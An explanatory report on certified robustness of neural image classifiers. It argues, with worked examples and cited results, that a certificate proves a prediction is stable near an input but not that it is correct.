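# Why certified robustness of a neural network does not establish that its outputs are correct

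## What a robustness certificate proves

Certified robustness is a field of machine-learning research in which researchers prove how a neural network behaves close to a given input. The network is usually one that sorts images into classes. For one image, a certificate is a proof that the network assigns the same class to every other image within a stated distance of it. That class may be wrong, so the certificate does not guarantee that the network classifies those images correctly. Engineers want such proofs for networks in cars, aircraft and hospitals, where an output that changes because of slight noise could do real harm.

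Research on certified robustness grew out of a security problem. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, trace it to papers of 2013 and 2014 by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors. Those papers showed that a perturbation too small for a person to notice could change the class that a trained network predicts. Researchers call the perturbed input an adversarial example. Many proposals for resistant networks followed, but better methods of searching for adversarial examples broke most of them. A failed search shows only that a specific attack found nothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate rules out every successful attack within a stated distance of the input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

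### The definitions

A classifier f is a function that assigns one class to each input. A neural network classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. It takes an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers in total.

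The distance between two inputs also needs a definition, and several are in use. Euclidean distance, or ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, so an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change slightly at once. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean distance of 1.0, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, allows a change of the full 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

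A certificate for f at an input x is a proof of the statement

for all x' within r of x, f(x') = f(x).

The number r is the certified radius, and the inputs within r of x make up the certified region. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius sound if the statement holds for it, and complete if the statement holds for no larger radius. Most methods guarantee only soundness, so the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction may be several times the certified radius. An input for which a method finds no certificate may still be in the middle of a large region where the prediction stays the same.

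Both sides of the equals sign in that statement are outputs of the classifier. Discussing correctness requires two more objects. The ground truth, written c, is the function that gives the right answer for each input, whether or not anyone has recorded that answer. The recorded label is the class that a dataset assigns to an input, and it may be wrong. A dataset has recorded labels only for the inputs it contains.

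A user would like the network to have region correctness, meaning that f(x') equals the true answer c(x') for every x' in the region that has one. The certificate instead compares each f(x') with f(x), the network's own prediction at x. The true answer c(x') does not come from the network and may vary from one x' to the next.

### A certificate worked out by hand

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is to bound how fast the network's scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L times d. The scores vary continuously and can have such a constant, but the predicted class cannot because it jumps from one class to another.

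Suppose that an image's scores are 4 for the top class and 1 for the runner-up, that L = 2, and that distances are Euclidean. The runner-up can't replace the top class unless their scores meet. The smallest change that makes them meet is for the top score to fall by 1.5 and the other to rise by 1.5, which moves the list of scores by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. Since the scores move at most twice as far as the input, the input must move by at least half that distance, about 1.06. Any other class starts from a score of 1 or lower, so it needs at least as large a change. Every image within 1.06 of this one therefore receives the same class.

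Brau and colleagues give the general formula:

r = (top score − runner-up score) / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p identifies the distance used. For Euclidean distance, p is 2, so q is also 2 and the divisor contains √2. The example then gives r = 3/(2√2), which is again about 1.06. For ℓ∞ distance, q is 1, and the same scores and constant would give r = 3/4.

Finding an L small enough to be useful is the hard part. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. The product of all the layers' constants is a valid L for the whole network, but in an ordinary trained network that product is usually very large, so the certified radius is close to zero. Much of the research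 therefore develops layers whose constant is 1 by construction and training methods that widen the margin between the top two scores. A large margin does not guarantee robustness by itself. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network that starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

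The calculation uses two scores and a constant, but not the true class of the image. If the image shows a handwritten 7 and the top score, 4, belongs to the class "1", the radius is still 1.06, and the theorem guarantees the prediction "1" throughout the region. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier that does not even take the image as input. It computes its Lipschitz bounds once in advance, with a separate bound for each pair of classes as a refinement of the single L above. After that, it needs only the list of scores and the radius that the user asks about, so it cannot check whether the prediction matches what the image shows.

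### Other routes to the same statement

Bound propagation checks one region of inputs at a time. It starts with the range each input number can take in the region and pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Each layer's values are enclosed by intervals or by pairs of linear functions. The result is a lower limit on the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score. If every limit is above zero, the prediction is constant across the region and the certificate holds. Otherwise the method is inconclusive, because the enclosures can be wider than the true ranges. For example, suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and class A has a fixed score of 1.5. Class B's score is the sum of two neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and one that outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1,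 so interval arithmetic allows the sum to reach 2 and cannot rule out class B. But the two neurons are never active together, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the prediction is always A.

Complete verification settles whether the network is robust in a region by producing either a proof or a counterexample. Some tools translate the network and the region into a system of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Others use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones. If the toy region is split at zero, one of the neurons is switched off on each half, so the sum is at most 1 and plain intervals suffice to prove the prediction A. However, the number of pieces can double with every split. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method is expected to be fast in all cases. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that even guaranteeing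 a fixed fraction of the true radius in reasonable time is impossible under the standard assumption that P differs from NP. Practical tools have still improved considerably. α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the field's annual competition in July 2026, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the entrant in a robustness problem receives a network and a description of a counterexample, which is an input inside a box around the given image for which the network predicts any of the other classes. A tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists. It earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

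Randomized smoothing takes a different line and replaces the classifier before certifying it. From any base classifier f, Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, imagine adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to it over and over and letting f vote on the noisy copies; g(x) is the class that f returns most often. If the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then g is constant within a Euclidean radius of

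(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 this comes to about 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which is why the method could handle large networks when others could not. Brau and colleagues show that the formula is a Lipschitz certificate in disguise: after the transformation Φ⁻¹ the vote shares have Lipschitz constant 1/σ, and the radius is once more a margin divided by a constant.

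Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so smoothing estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its probability. They set the limit so that at most 0.1% of runs would issue a false certificate, which means that each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. That confidence accounts only for the risk of an unlucky sample of noise, so a picture of a cat that the network classifies as a dog under almost any noise still gets the class "dog", a large radius and 99.9% confidence.

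These guarantees are theorems, but the programs that apply them can contain errors. Tobler and colleagues exploited a coding mistake in a published Lipschitz certifier. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits was correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but they found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified points. Rounding can also make certificates false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier that is right about a network in exact arithmetic can be wrong about the same network as a computer runs it. Fixing such faults makes the certificates of stability true but does not show that the network's outputs are correct, so the rest of this report assumes that every certificate is sound.

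### Where a label comes in

Some terms in this literature can mislead readers into thinking that someone has checked the network's answers. Szász and colleagues describe verification as showing that all inputs in a neighbourhood have the same "class label" as the centre, but they define the label as the network's own top-scoring class. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability that their prediction routine returns "an incorrect answer", meaning a class other than g(x), the smoothed classifier's output, regardless of what the image shows. Ladner and colleagues remark that competition organisers generally do not know the ground truth of a problem beforehand, but the ground truth here is whether the network is stable in the input box.

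Li and colleagues include the true label of the centre, y₀, in the verification problem, but this adds only a check that the network's prediction at the centre, f(x), equals y₀, which needs no verifier. For each other class, they find the smallest value in the region of the score for y₀ minus the score for that class, and they certify the point if all these values are above zero. If the network predicts y₀ at the centre, then y₀ and f(x) are the same class, and the problem is identical to the one without the true label. If the network predicts another class, the difference for that class is already negative at the centre, so the point fails before any search of the region. The label also stays fixed while x' ranges over the region, so any x' that the network assigns to another class counts as an adversarial example, even if x' has become a picture of that class. The definition assumes that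 the true class does not change inside the region, and no step of the verification tests this.

Researchers rank certified classifiers by certified robust accuracy, which depends on the same single comparison between the prediction and the recorded label. Certified robust accuracy at radius r (also called certified accuracy or verified robust accuracy) is the share of test points whose prediction equals the recorded label and whose certified radius is at least r. The point in the worked example, with its certified radius of 1.06, counts towards this share at every radius up to 1.06 if its prediction matches the recorded label and at no radius if it doesn't, although the certificate is the same in both cases.

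A certificate therefore relies on only one recorded label per test point, which belongs to the image at the centre. One of the competition's benchmarks covers all images within an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 from a CIFAR-10 test image, meaning that each of the 3,072 colour values may go down one step, stay the same, or go up one step. If the test image has no values at the extremes, this range contains 3 to the power of 3,072 different images, a number with 1,466 digits, and only the test image itself has a recorded label.

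The percentage also combines several kinds of failure. On a sample of 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. The 18-point gap consists of images whose prediction matched the recorded label but whose certified radius was below 0.5. Some of the remaining third may well have received a wrong class with a radius of 0.5 or more, since the procedure does not use labels when it issues certificates, but the published figure does not show how many.

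In October 2026, Brau and colleagues stated explicitly that certification, as they define it, establishes that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require access to the ground truth at the moment of prediction, and that "no current paradigm comes close". The distinction between stability and correctness follows from the definition, so it needs no experimental support. The remark about current paradigms is a judgement that they make in passing, without arguing for it. It is also broader than the definitions require, because a constant prediction is correct across a region whenever it is correct at the centre and the true class does not change within the region.

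## When a constant prediction is a correct one

Where a certificate holds, the network is correct across the region exactly when its prediction at the centre is correct and the true answer is the same throughout the region. This statement covers only inputs that have a true answer, and it assumes that the centre is one of them. The restriction is needed because some inputs have no right answer. For example, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) cites 1992 work by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, and the characters often looked meaningless to the labellers.

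Let f(x') = f(x) for all x' within r of x. Then

f(x') = c(x') for every x' in the region that has a true answer

if and only if

f(x) = c(x), and c(x') = c(x) for every x' in the region that has a true answer.

For the "if" direction, take any such x'. Then f(x') = f(x) by the certificate, f(x) = c(x) because the prediction at the centre is correct, and c(x) = c(x') because c is constant on the region, so f(x') = c(x'). For the "only if" direction, suppose f is correct on the whole region. The centre belongs to the region, so f(x) = c(x). For any other x' in the region, c(x') = f(x') = f(x) = c(x), so c is constant there. Both directions use the certificate only for the equality f(x') = f(x).

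The requirement on the truth is easier to use as a distance. The label radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input whose true class is different. If the certified radius r is smaller than the label radius, the truth is constant across the region, and a correct prediction at x is enough for region correctness. If r is larger, the region contains inputs from at least two true classes that all receive the same prediction, so the certificate proves that the network misclassifies at least one of them. If the two distances are equal, the outcome depends on whether an input exactly at that distance belongs to a different class. A larger certified radius is a stronger guarantee of stability, but the truth is less likely to be constant across the larger region.

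### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. The true class is A below 5 and B from 5 upwards. The network predicts A below 6 and B from 6 upwards, so it is wrong only between 5 and 6. The table gives four centres, each with a radius at which a certificate holds.

| Centre | Certified radius | Region | Prediction at the centre | Label radius | Part of the region with a wrong prediction |
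|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 | right | 2 | none |
| 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 to 5.5 | right | 0.5 | a quarter |
| 5.2 | 0.5 | 4.7 to 5.7 | wrong | 0.2 | 70% |
| 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 to 5.9 | wrong | 0.5 | all |

The network classifies every input correctly only in the region around 3. It also classifies 4.5 correctly, so that point counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius 1, even though the network predicts A for the inputs from 5 to 5.5, which belong to class B. The prediction at 5.2 is wrong, but it is right for the inputs below 5 in that region. The network is wrong across the whole region around 5.5. That point counts as a failure if the dataset records its true class, B, but as a success at radius 0.4 if an annotator has recorded A by mistake.

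A perfect classifier would score worse than this network at 4.5 because it changes its prediction at 5, so it has no certificate at 4.5 with r = 1. Brau and colleagues note that the largest possible certificate at an input is the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. For a perfect classifier, that distance is the label radius, which is 0.5 here.

### Three definitions of failure

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack; according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), there is no universally agreed definition even for two classes and Euclidean distance. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the main definitions by what they compare with f(x'), the prediction at a perturbed input x':

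- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x);
- error region: f(x') ≠ c(x').

A certificate rules out prediction changes in its region. Recent verification work, such as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), still defines local robustness as the absence of such changes. If the recorded label is true, certified robust accuracy also rules out corrupted instances, because every x' in the region must receive the true class of x. Region correctness is the absence of error-region failures, meaning that every x' receives its own true class.

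For some applications, the corrupted-instance definition is the right one. It treats x as the real input and x' as a damaged copy, and the classifier's task is to recover the class of x. If faulty pixels in a camera alter the picture of a stop sign, the right answer still depends on the sign in the road. When "correct" means c(x), a certificate and a correct prediction at the centre together prove that the output is correct. However, a small difference between two images can also come from a difference in the world. If one scan differs slightly from another because a tumour has grown, the right answer for the second scan is c(x'), and the proof no longer applies. Even where the corrupted-instance definition fits, the user of a deployed network typically sees only the damaged copy and can't check the prediction for the original.

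In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) turn two of these definitions into risks, meaning probabilities of failure when x is drawn at random from the data distribution. The "exact in the ball" risk (Definition 1) is the probability that some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ c(x'), an error-region failure. The "constant in the ball" risk (Definition 2) is the probability that some x' within r of x has f(x') ≠ c(x), a corrupted instance. (The paper's introduction swaps the symbols for the two risks, so the numbered definitions are the ones to follow.) Despite its name, the constant-in-the-ball risk can be high even when the prediction is constant. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that a classifier that gives every input the same class is always certifiably robust. Its constant-in-the-ball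 risk is the share of inputs that belong to other classes.

The definitions give different numbers on the line. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and r = 0.4.

- A prediction change is possible for the 8% of inputs within 0.4 of the network's boundary at 6.
- The constant-in-the-ball risk is 14%. It consists of the 10% of inputs that the network misclassifies and another 4%, between 6 and 6.4, that it classifies correctly but close to its own boundary.
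- The exact-in-the-ball risk is 18%, because it also includes the inputs between 4.6 and 5. The network classifies these correctly and a certificate holds at radius 0.4, but each lies within 0.4 of inputs whose true class is B.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls the final 4% the ground truth boundary risk. It is the probability that the network is right at x and that x lies within r of the true boundary but not within r of the network's own. At these inputs the certificate is valid, but some prediction within r of x is wrong. Neither certified robust accuracy nor ordinary accuracy counts these cases as errors. The perfect classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 8%.

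### Opposite rankings of the same classifiers

In some problems, a useless classifier has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than one that is always correct. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity. Inputs are strings of bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The true class depends on whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is even or odd. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true class, so the label radius is 1 everywhere. Suppose the classifier f is identical to the true function c. It never makes an error, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. But for every x, flipping one chosen bit gives an x' with f(x') ≠ c(x), so the constant-in-the-ball risk of f is 1 for every radius of at least 1.

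Gourdeau compares this with a classifier that always answers "even". If all strings are equally likely, it is right half the time and its prediction never changes, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/2. Its certified robust accuracy at radius 1 would be 50%, while the true function's would be 0%. The exact-in-the-ball risk reverses the order. The constant classifier's risk is 1, because every string either is odd or becomes odd after one flip.

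Parity is an extreme case because every input has a neighbor with a different correct answer. The same reversal occurs for a simpler rule, the monotone conjunction, which answers "yes" when all of k chosen bits are 1 and "no" otherwise. A single flip can change the answer if all k bits are 1 or exactly one is 0, which is true of (k + 1)/2^k of all strings. With k = 3, the true rule therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 4/8 at radius 1, while a classifier that always answers "no" has a risk of 1/8. Gourdeau proves that "always no" has a lower risk than the true rule at this radius for every monotone conjunction.

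Conjunctions also show how a classifier can have large certified radii because it misses most inputs whose true answer is "yes". Suppose the true rule requires 10 particular bits to be 1, and the classifier requires those 10 and 30 others. On random strings both nearly always answer "no", and they disagree on only about 0.1% of them. A formula from Diochnos and colleagues puts the average number of flips needed to change a conjunction's answer at half the number of bits it uses (plus a negligible term), which is 20 for this classifier. A random string has on average five zeros among the 10 bits in the true rule. Flipping those zeros to ones makes the true answer "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" unless the 30 extra bits are all ones too. The average distance to an error is therefore about 5 flips, a quarter of the average distance to a change of prediction.

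Ordinary learning can produce this pattern. Diochnos and colleagues find it in conjunctions produced by FIND-S, a textbook algorithm that starts by requiring every bit and drops a requirement only when a "yes" example contradicts it. When "yes" examples are rare, many superfluous requirements remain. The resulting classifier looks accurate on random data and robust under the prediction-change definition, although errors lie close to most inputs.

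### What labels at the centres leave open

Gourdeau and colleagues show that even unlimited labelled data may not determine the true class inside the regions. In their example, the first two bits of every string that occurs in the data are equal. The true rule is either that the class equals the first bit or that it equals the second. Both rules give the same labels on every dataset, so no learner can tell which one is true. Flipping one of the two bits makes them differ, and the rules then disagree. Any prediction there is wrong under one of the rules, so a classifier's exact-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2 under at least one of them.

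The example can be extended to include certificates. Suppose the first three bits are always equal in the data, and the classifier takes their majority vote. It is right on every string that occurs. Flipping one bit of such a string cannot change the majority, so a certificate with r = 1 holds there. If the true class is also the majority, the classifier is correct throughout every certified region. If the true class is the first bit alone, every certified region contains an error, at the string with the first bit flipped. The classifier, the certificates and the labels in the data are the same in both cases, so none of them can be used to tell which case is real.

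Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a low exact-in-the-ball risk for every data distribution, even if only one bit may change. The only exceptions are trivial problems with at most two candidate rules that disagree on every input. Gourdeau notes that Montasser and co-authors proved guarantees for the constant-in-the-ball risk that hold for any distribution. This is not very surprising, because that definition treats the label of x as the right answer for every x' around it. For the exact-in-the-ball risk, Gourdeau shows that even if the learner can ask for true labels near its training points, the amount of data needed to learn conjunctions on uniformly random strings still grows exponentially with the number of bits that may change.

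Some assumption about the truth between the labelled inputs is therefore necessary. The usual one is that the true label is constant within one fixed radius of every input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes the problem with using a single radius. If the regions around two differently labelled points intersect, no classifier can be constant on both regions and correct at both points. A radius small enough to avoid this gives up robustness at points far from any boundary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, construct distributions with well-separated classes where a slightly too large radius makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of the data.

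Chowdhury and Urner propose that the radius should vary with x instead. A classifier should be constant around x for as far as an ideal classifier is, and a change of prediction beyond that distance may be justified. Since the ideal classifier is unknown, they use the distance from x to the nearest example in the dataset with a different label. They then give the label of x to all inputs within a fraction of that distance. If the fraction is one half or less, no input receives two different labels.

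These regions can still include inputs of another class. Suppose the only labelled inputs on the line are 3, in class A, and 9, in class B. Half the distance between them is 3, so the region around 3 extends to 6, and inputs between 5 and 6 are labelled A although their true class is B. A classifier fitted to these regions would make the same error as the network in the table. If the recorded labels are true, the distance to the nearest differently labelled example is never smaller than the label radius, but it can be much larger, because the nearest input of another class may not be in the dataset.

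Balcan and colleagues assume instead that the truth belongs to a known set of candidate rules. Their learner keeps every candidate that fits the training labels. It outputs a prediction with a "reliability radius" only where the remaining candidates agree, and it abstains elsewhere. If the candidates on the line are all rules that switch once from A to B, the labels at 3 and 9 leave those that switch between these two points. All of them give A up to 3, so at the input 2 the learner predicts A with a reliability radius of 1. At 4.5 the candidates disagree and the learner abstains, although the network in the table has a certificate of radius 1 there.

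The reliability radius is stronger than a certified radius because its guarantee is about the true class. That guarantee depends on the true rule being among the candidates. This is easy to accept for a line with a single boundary, but for photographs it seems hard to write down a set of rules that is sure to include the true one and is also small enough for its members to agree on many images.

### When the definitions agree, and why researchers use the measurable ones

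All three definitions agree at x under two assumptions that Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, f(x) = c(x), and truth proximity, c(x') = c(x) for all x' close to x, because the prediction is then always compared with the same class. Truth proximity alone is enough to make the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. The if-and-only-if statement requires both assumptions, so anyone who treats a certificate as a proof of correctness has assumed both. Balcan and colleagues describe truth proximity as a common assumption, usually in the form that people can't perceive perturbations within a small distance. Gourdeau considers it generally reasonable for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look very different, but not necessarily for MNIST, where a 3 could easily become an 8. Researchers can investigate whether truth proximity holds by having people relabel images from certified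 regions and by measuring the distances between classes in real data.

The assumption need not hold perfectly to be useful, at least for random perturbations. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) contains a result of this kind. If a classifier has accuracy α, and a random perturbation changes its prediction with probability at most δ and the true class with probability at most ε, then its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least α − ε − δ. This is because a correct prediction can become wrong only if the prediction or the true class changes. With 95% accuracy, δ = 1% and ε = 2%, at least 92% of the perturbed inputs are classified correctly. Certificates at every input would reduce δ to zero but would not change α or ε.

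Another way to avoid penalising a perfect classifier is to ignore perturbations that change the true class. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does this on the grounds that a wrong prediction at such a point is an ordinary classification error. The perfect classifier on the line then has no adversarial failures, but neither does the flawed network at 4.5, since its wrong predictions from 5 to 5.5 now count as ordinary errors. Testing detects those errors only if the test set includes inputs from that interval.

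Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the standard, with the other two as approximations for when the true label at x' is unavailable, as it nearly always is in practice. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" because perturbed points usually have no labels. They define their own risks using the corrupted-instance definition, which requires only the classifier and one label per test point.

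If the inputs are bit strings, someone who could ask for the true class of any input could in principle check a whole region one string at a time. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that this is impossible with real-valued inputs because the region contains infinitely many points. They suggest that known properties of both the classifier and the true labeling, such as a Lipschitz bound or a large margin, could make the exact-in-the-ball risk computable in finite time. Certification researchers have found ways to establish such properties for the classifier, but nobody has a formula for the true class of a photograph, so the same methods can't be applied to it.

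Once a network is in use, even the true label of the centre is unknown. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) covers networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Guarantees about their worst-case accuracy require true labels, so for deployment the paper proposes measuring stability instead, by checking whether more than a chosen share of the pixel predictions would stay the same under any attack of a given size. In one example, a medical image with polyps, the relevant attack changes the network's prediction from polyp to benign for as many pixels as possible. A bound on that attack limits how much of a detected polyp can disappear from the output. If the network missed the polyp to begin with, the same kind of guarantee applies to its wrong benign predictions.

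## Counts of certified predictions that are wrong or scored against a wrong label

A prediction can be correct across a region only if it is correct at the region's centre. Test sets provide evidence of whether it is, because they record a label for every centre. Researchers can certify as many of a network's predictions as possible and count the certified ones that disagree with the labels. Certified robust accuracy does not include this count.

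Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 test images and a verifier tries to certify each prediction at one fixed radius. The numbers are invented:

| Prediction | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Certified robust accuracy is 60%. Someone who uses the network sees certificates but no labels, so they need to know how often certified predictions are correct. Of the 650 certified predictions, 600 are correct, or about 92%, compared with 200 of the 350 predictions without a certificate, or about 57%. A certificate is good evidence here that a prediction is correct, but 50 certified predictions are wrong, and the user can't tell them from the other 600.

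The usual published figures are not enough to calculate the 92%. An accuracy of 80% and a certified robust accuracy of 60% determine only the first row of the table. Depending on how many of the 200 wrong predictions the verifier certified, the share of certified predictions that are right could be anywhere from 100%, if it certified none, to 75%, if it certified all of them, which is below the network's overall accuracy of 80%.

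The 92% also depends on how often the network is right overall. Right predictions receive certificates three times as often as wrong ones (75% against 25%), so a certificate raises the odds that a prediction is right from 4:1 to 12:1. If the network were right on only half of a set of harder images and the certification rates stayed the same, the odds would rise from 1:1 to only 3:1, and a quarter of its certified predictions would be wrong.

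### Certified errors on familiar images

*Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, reports how many certified predictions were right and how many were wrong for four small networks trained on ten classes of German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. They used bound propagation to try to certify the predictions for 4,800 test images at 400 ℓ∞ radii. One of the networks was an ordinary convolutional network with an accuracy of 92.7%. At a radius of about 0.003, its predictions were right and certified for roughly 75% of the test images, and wrong and certified for roughly 1%, or about 50 images. About 99% of its certified predictions were therefore right.

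Two networks with a simpler, fully connected design were about 85% accurate. At the radius where about 2% of the images had a wrong but certified prediction, only about 50% had a correct and certified one, so about 4% of the certified predictions were wrong.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.003 is less than one brightness step (1/255), so the region contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store. Larger radii remove certificates from wrong predictions faster than from right ones. In a rounded example from the paper, a larger radius reduces the share of predictions that are right and certified from 90% to 80%, and the share that are wrong and certified from 8% to 2%. A user who accepted only certified predictions at that larger radius would lose a ninth of the right answers and avoid three quarters of the errors, but about one in 40 of the accepted answers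 would still be wrong.

The likely reason is that wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the network's decision boundary. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, measured this tendency by using a fast attack to estimate each input's radius, the distance to the nearest change of prediction. These estimates are not proven. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the median ℓ∞ radius was 0.000891 for right predictions and 0.000167 for wrong ones. If one right and one wrong prediction are picked at random, the right one has the larger radius about 83% of the time and the wrong one about 17%.

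Yan and Weng made the same network more robust by training it on adversarial examples, but this separation did not improve. The median radius rose to 0.003338 for right predictions and 0.000491 for wrong ones, and the 83% barely changed. A user who trusts every prediction with a radius above 0.0003 would reject more than half of the original network's errors but accept more than half of the retrained network's. A threshold that works for one network may therefore not work for a more robust one.

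Training can also target robust but wrong predictions directly. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues report in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (2022) that robustly trained models are often "both robust and inaccurate on numerous samples", which gives users a false sense of safety. They train networks to be robust only on inputs the networks classify correctly, and let them abstain where they are not robust. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, this raised one model's ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0% and its robust accuracy, measured with attacks rather than certificates, from 26.2% to 87.8%.

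*RAT* pursues a similar aim by pushing misclassified training examples towards the boundary and correctly classified ones away from it. By contrast, *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) trains the network to keep its outputs steady around misclassified examples. It reports a certified score of 62.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This method can raise certified robust accuracy because a steadier network may gain certificates for right answers, while certificates for wrong answers do not lower the score.

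The count of certified errors also depends on the condition an image must meet to be certified. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) deals with attacks that may change every pixel inside a small patch of the image. Of 8,751 ImageNet images that the network misclassified, one method certified none and another certified one. The second method's count does not show that stable errors are rare, because the method requires the network to predict the true label wherever a mask covers part of the image. An image that gets the same wrong class under every mask fails this condition.

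Results for randomized smoothing fit the pattern that Franco and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet test images using 100 noisy copies of each. Their procedure returned the true label for 65% of the images and abstained on 12%, so it returned a wrong label for the remaining 23%. Most of the abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong, so abstaining filtered out errors, but about a quarter of the labels it returned were still wrong. These are not counts of certified errors, because the procedure returns a label without a radius.

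### When the images change

The traffic-sign results come from test images that resemble the training images. Franco and colleagues also blurred, rotated or rescaled the test images by random amounts and certified the predictions again. The table shows results for two convolutional networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. "Separation" is the percentage of pairs, each with one right and one wrong prediction, in which the right prediction is certified to a larger radius, and guessing would score 50%.

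| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary | Separation, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Separation, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

On the rescaled images, the ordinary network is wrong 61% of the time, and its certified radii are almost useless for identifying which predictions are wrong. A user would therefore lose the benefit of certificates when errors became common.

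Franco and colleagues see a strong relationship between accuracy and certified robustness, because both fall as the images become harder. The relationship is weaker across networks. The larger fully connected network was slightly more accurate than the smaller one (85.4% against 84.8%) but had a lower separation (75.8% against 81.4%), and the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one but had a higher separation.

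Their conclusion that certificates are a useful safety measure seems justified for familiar data, because an engineer who knows that incoming images resemble the test set can estimate how often certified predictions will be right. This estimate is statistical evidence about a population of images, not proof that any particular prediction is right. It can also become badly wrong without any certificate becoming false, since the proof of stability is as valid for a rescaled sign as for a normal one.

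### Certificates for inputs that have no true class

A network for traffic signs will assign a traffic-sign class to a photograph of a frog, even though none of its classes is correct, and a verifier will certify that class if it stays the same throughout the region centred on the photograph.

Franco and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can easily receive certificates for inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces, and within each piece every score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows roughly in proportion to the factor, and the certified radius can grow with it.

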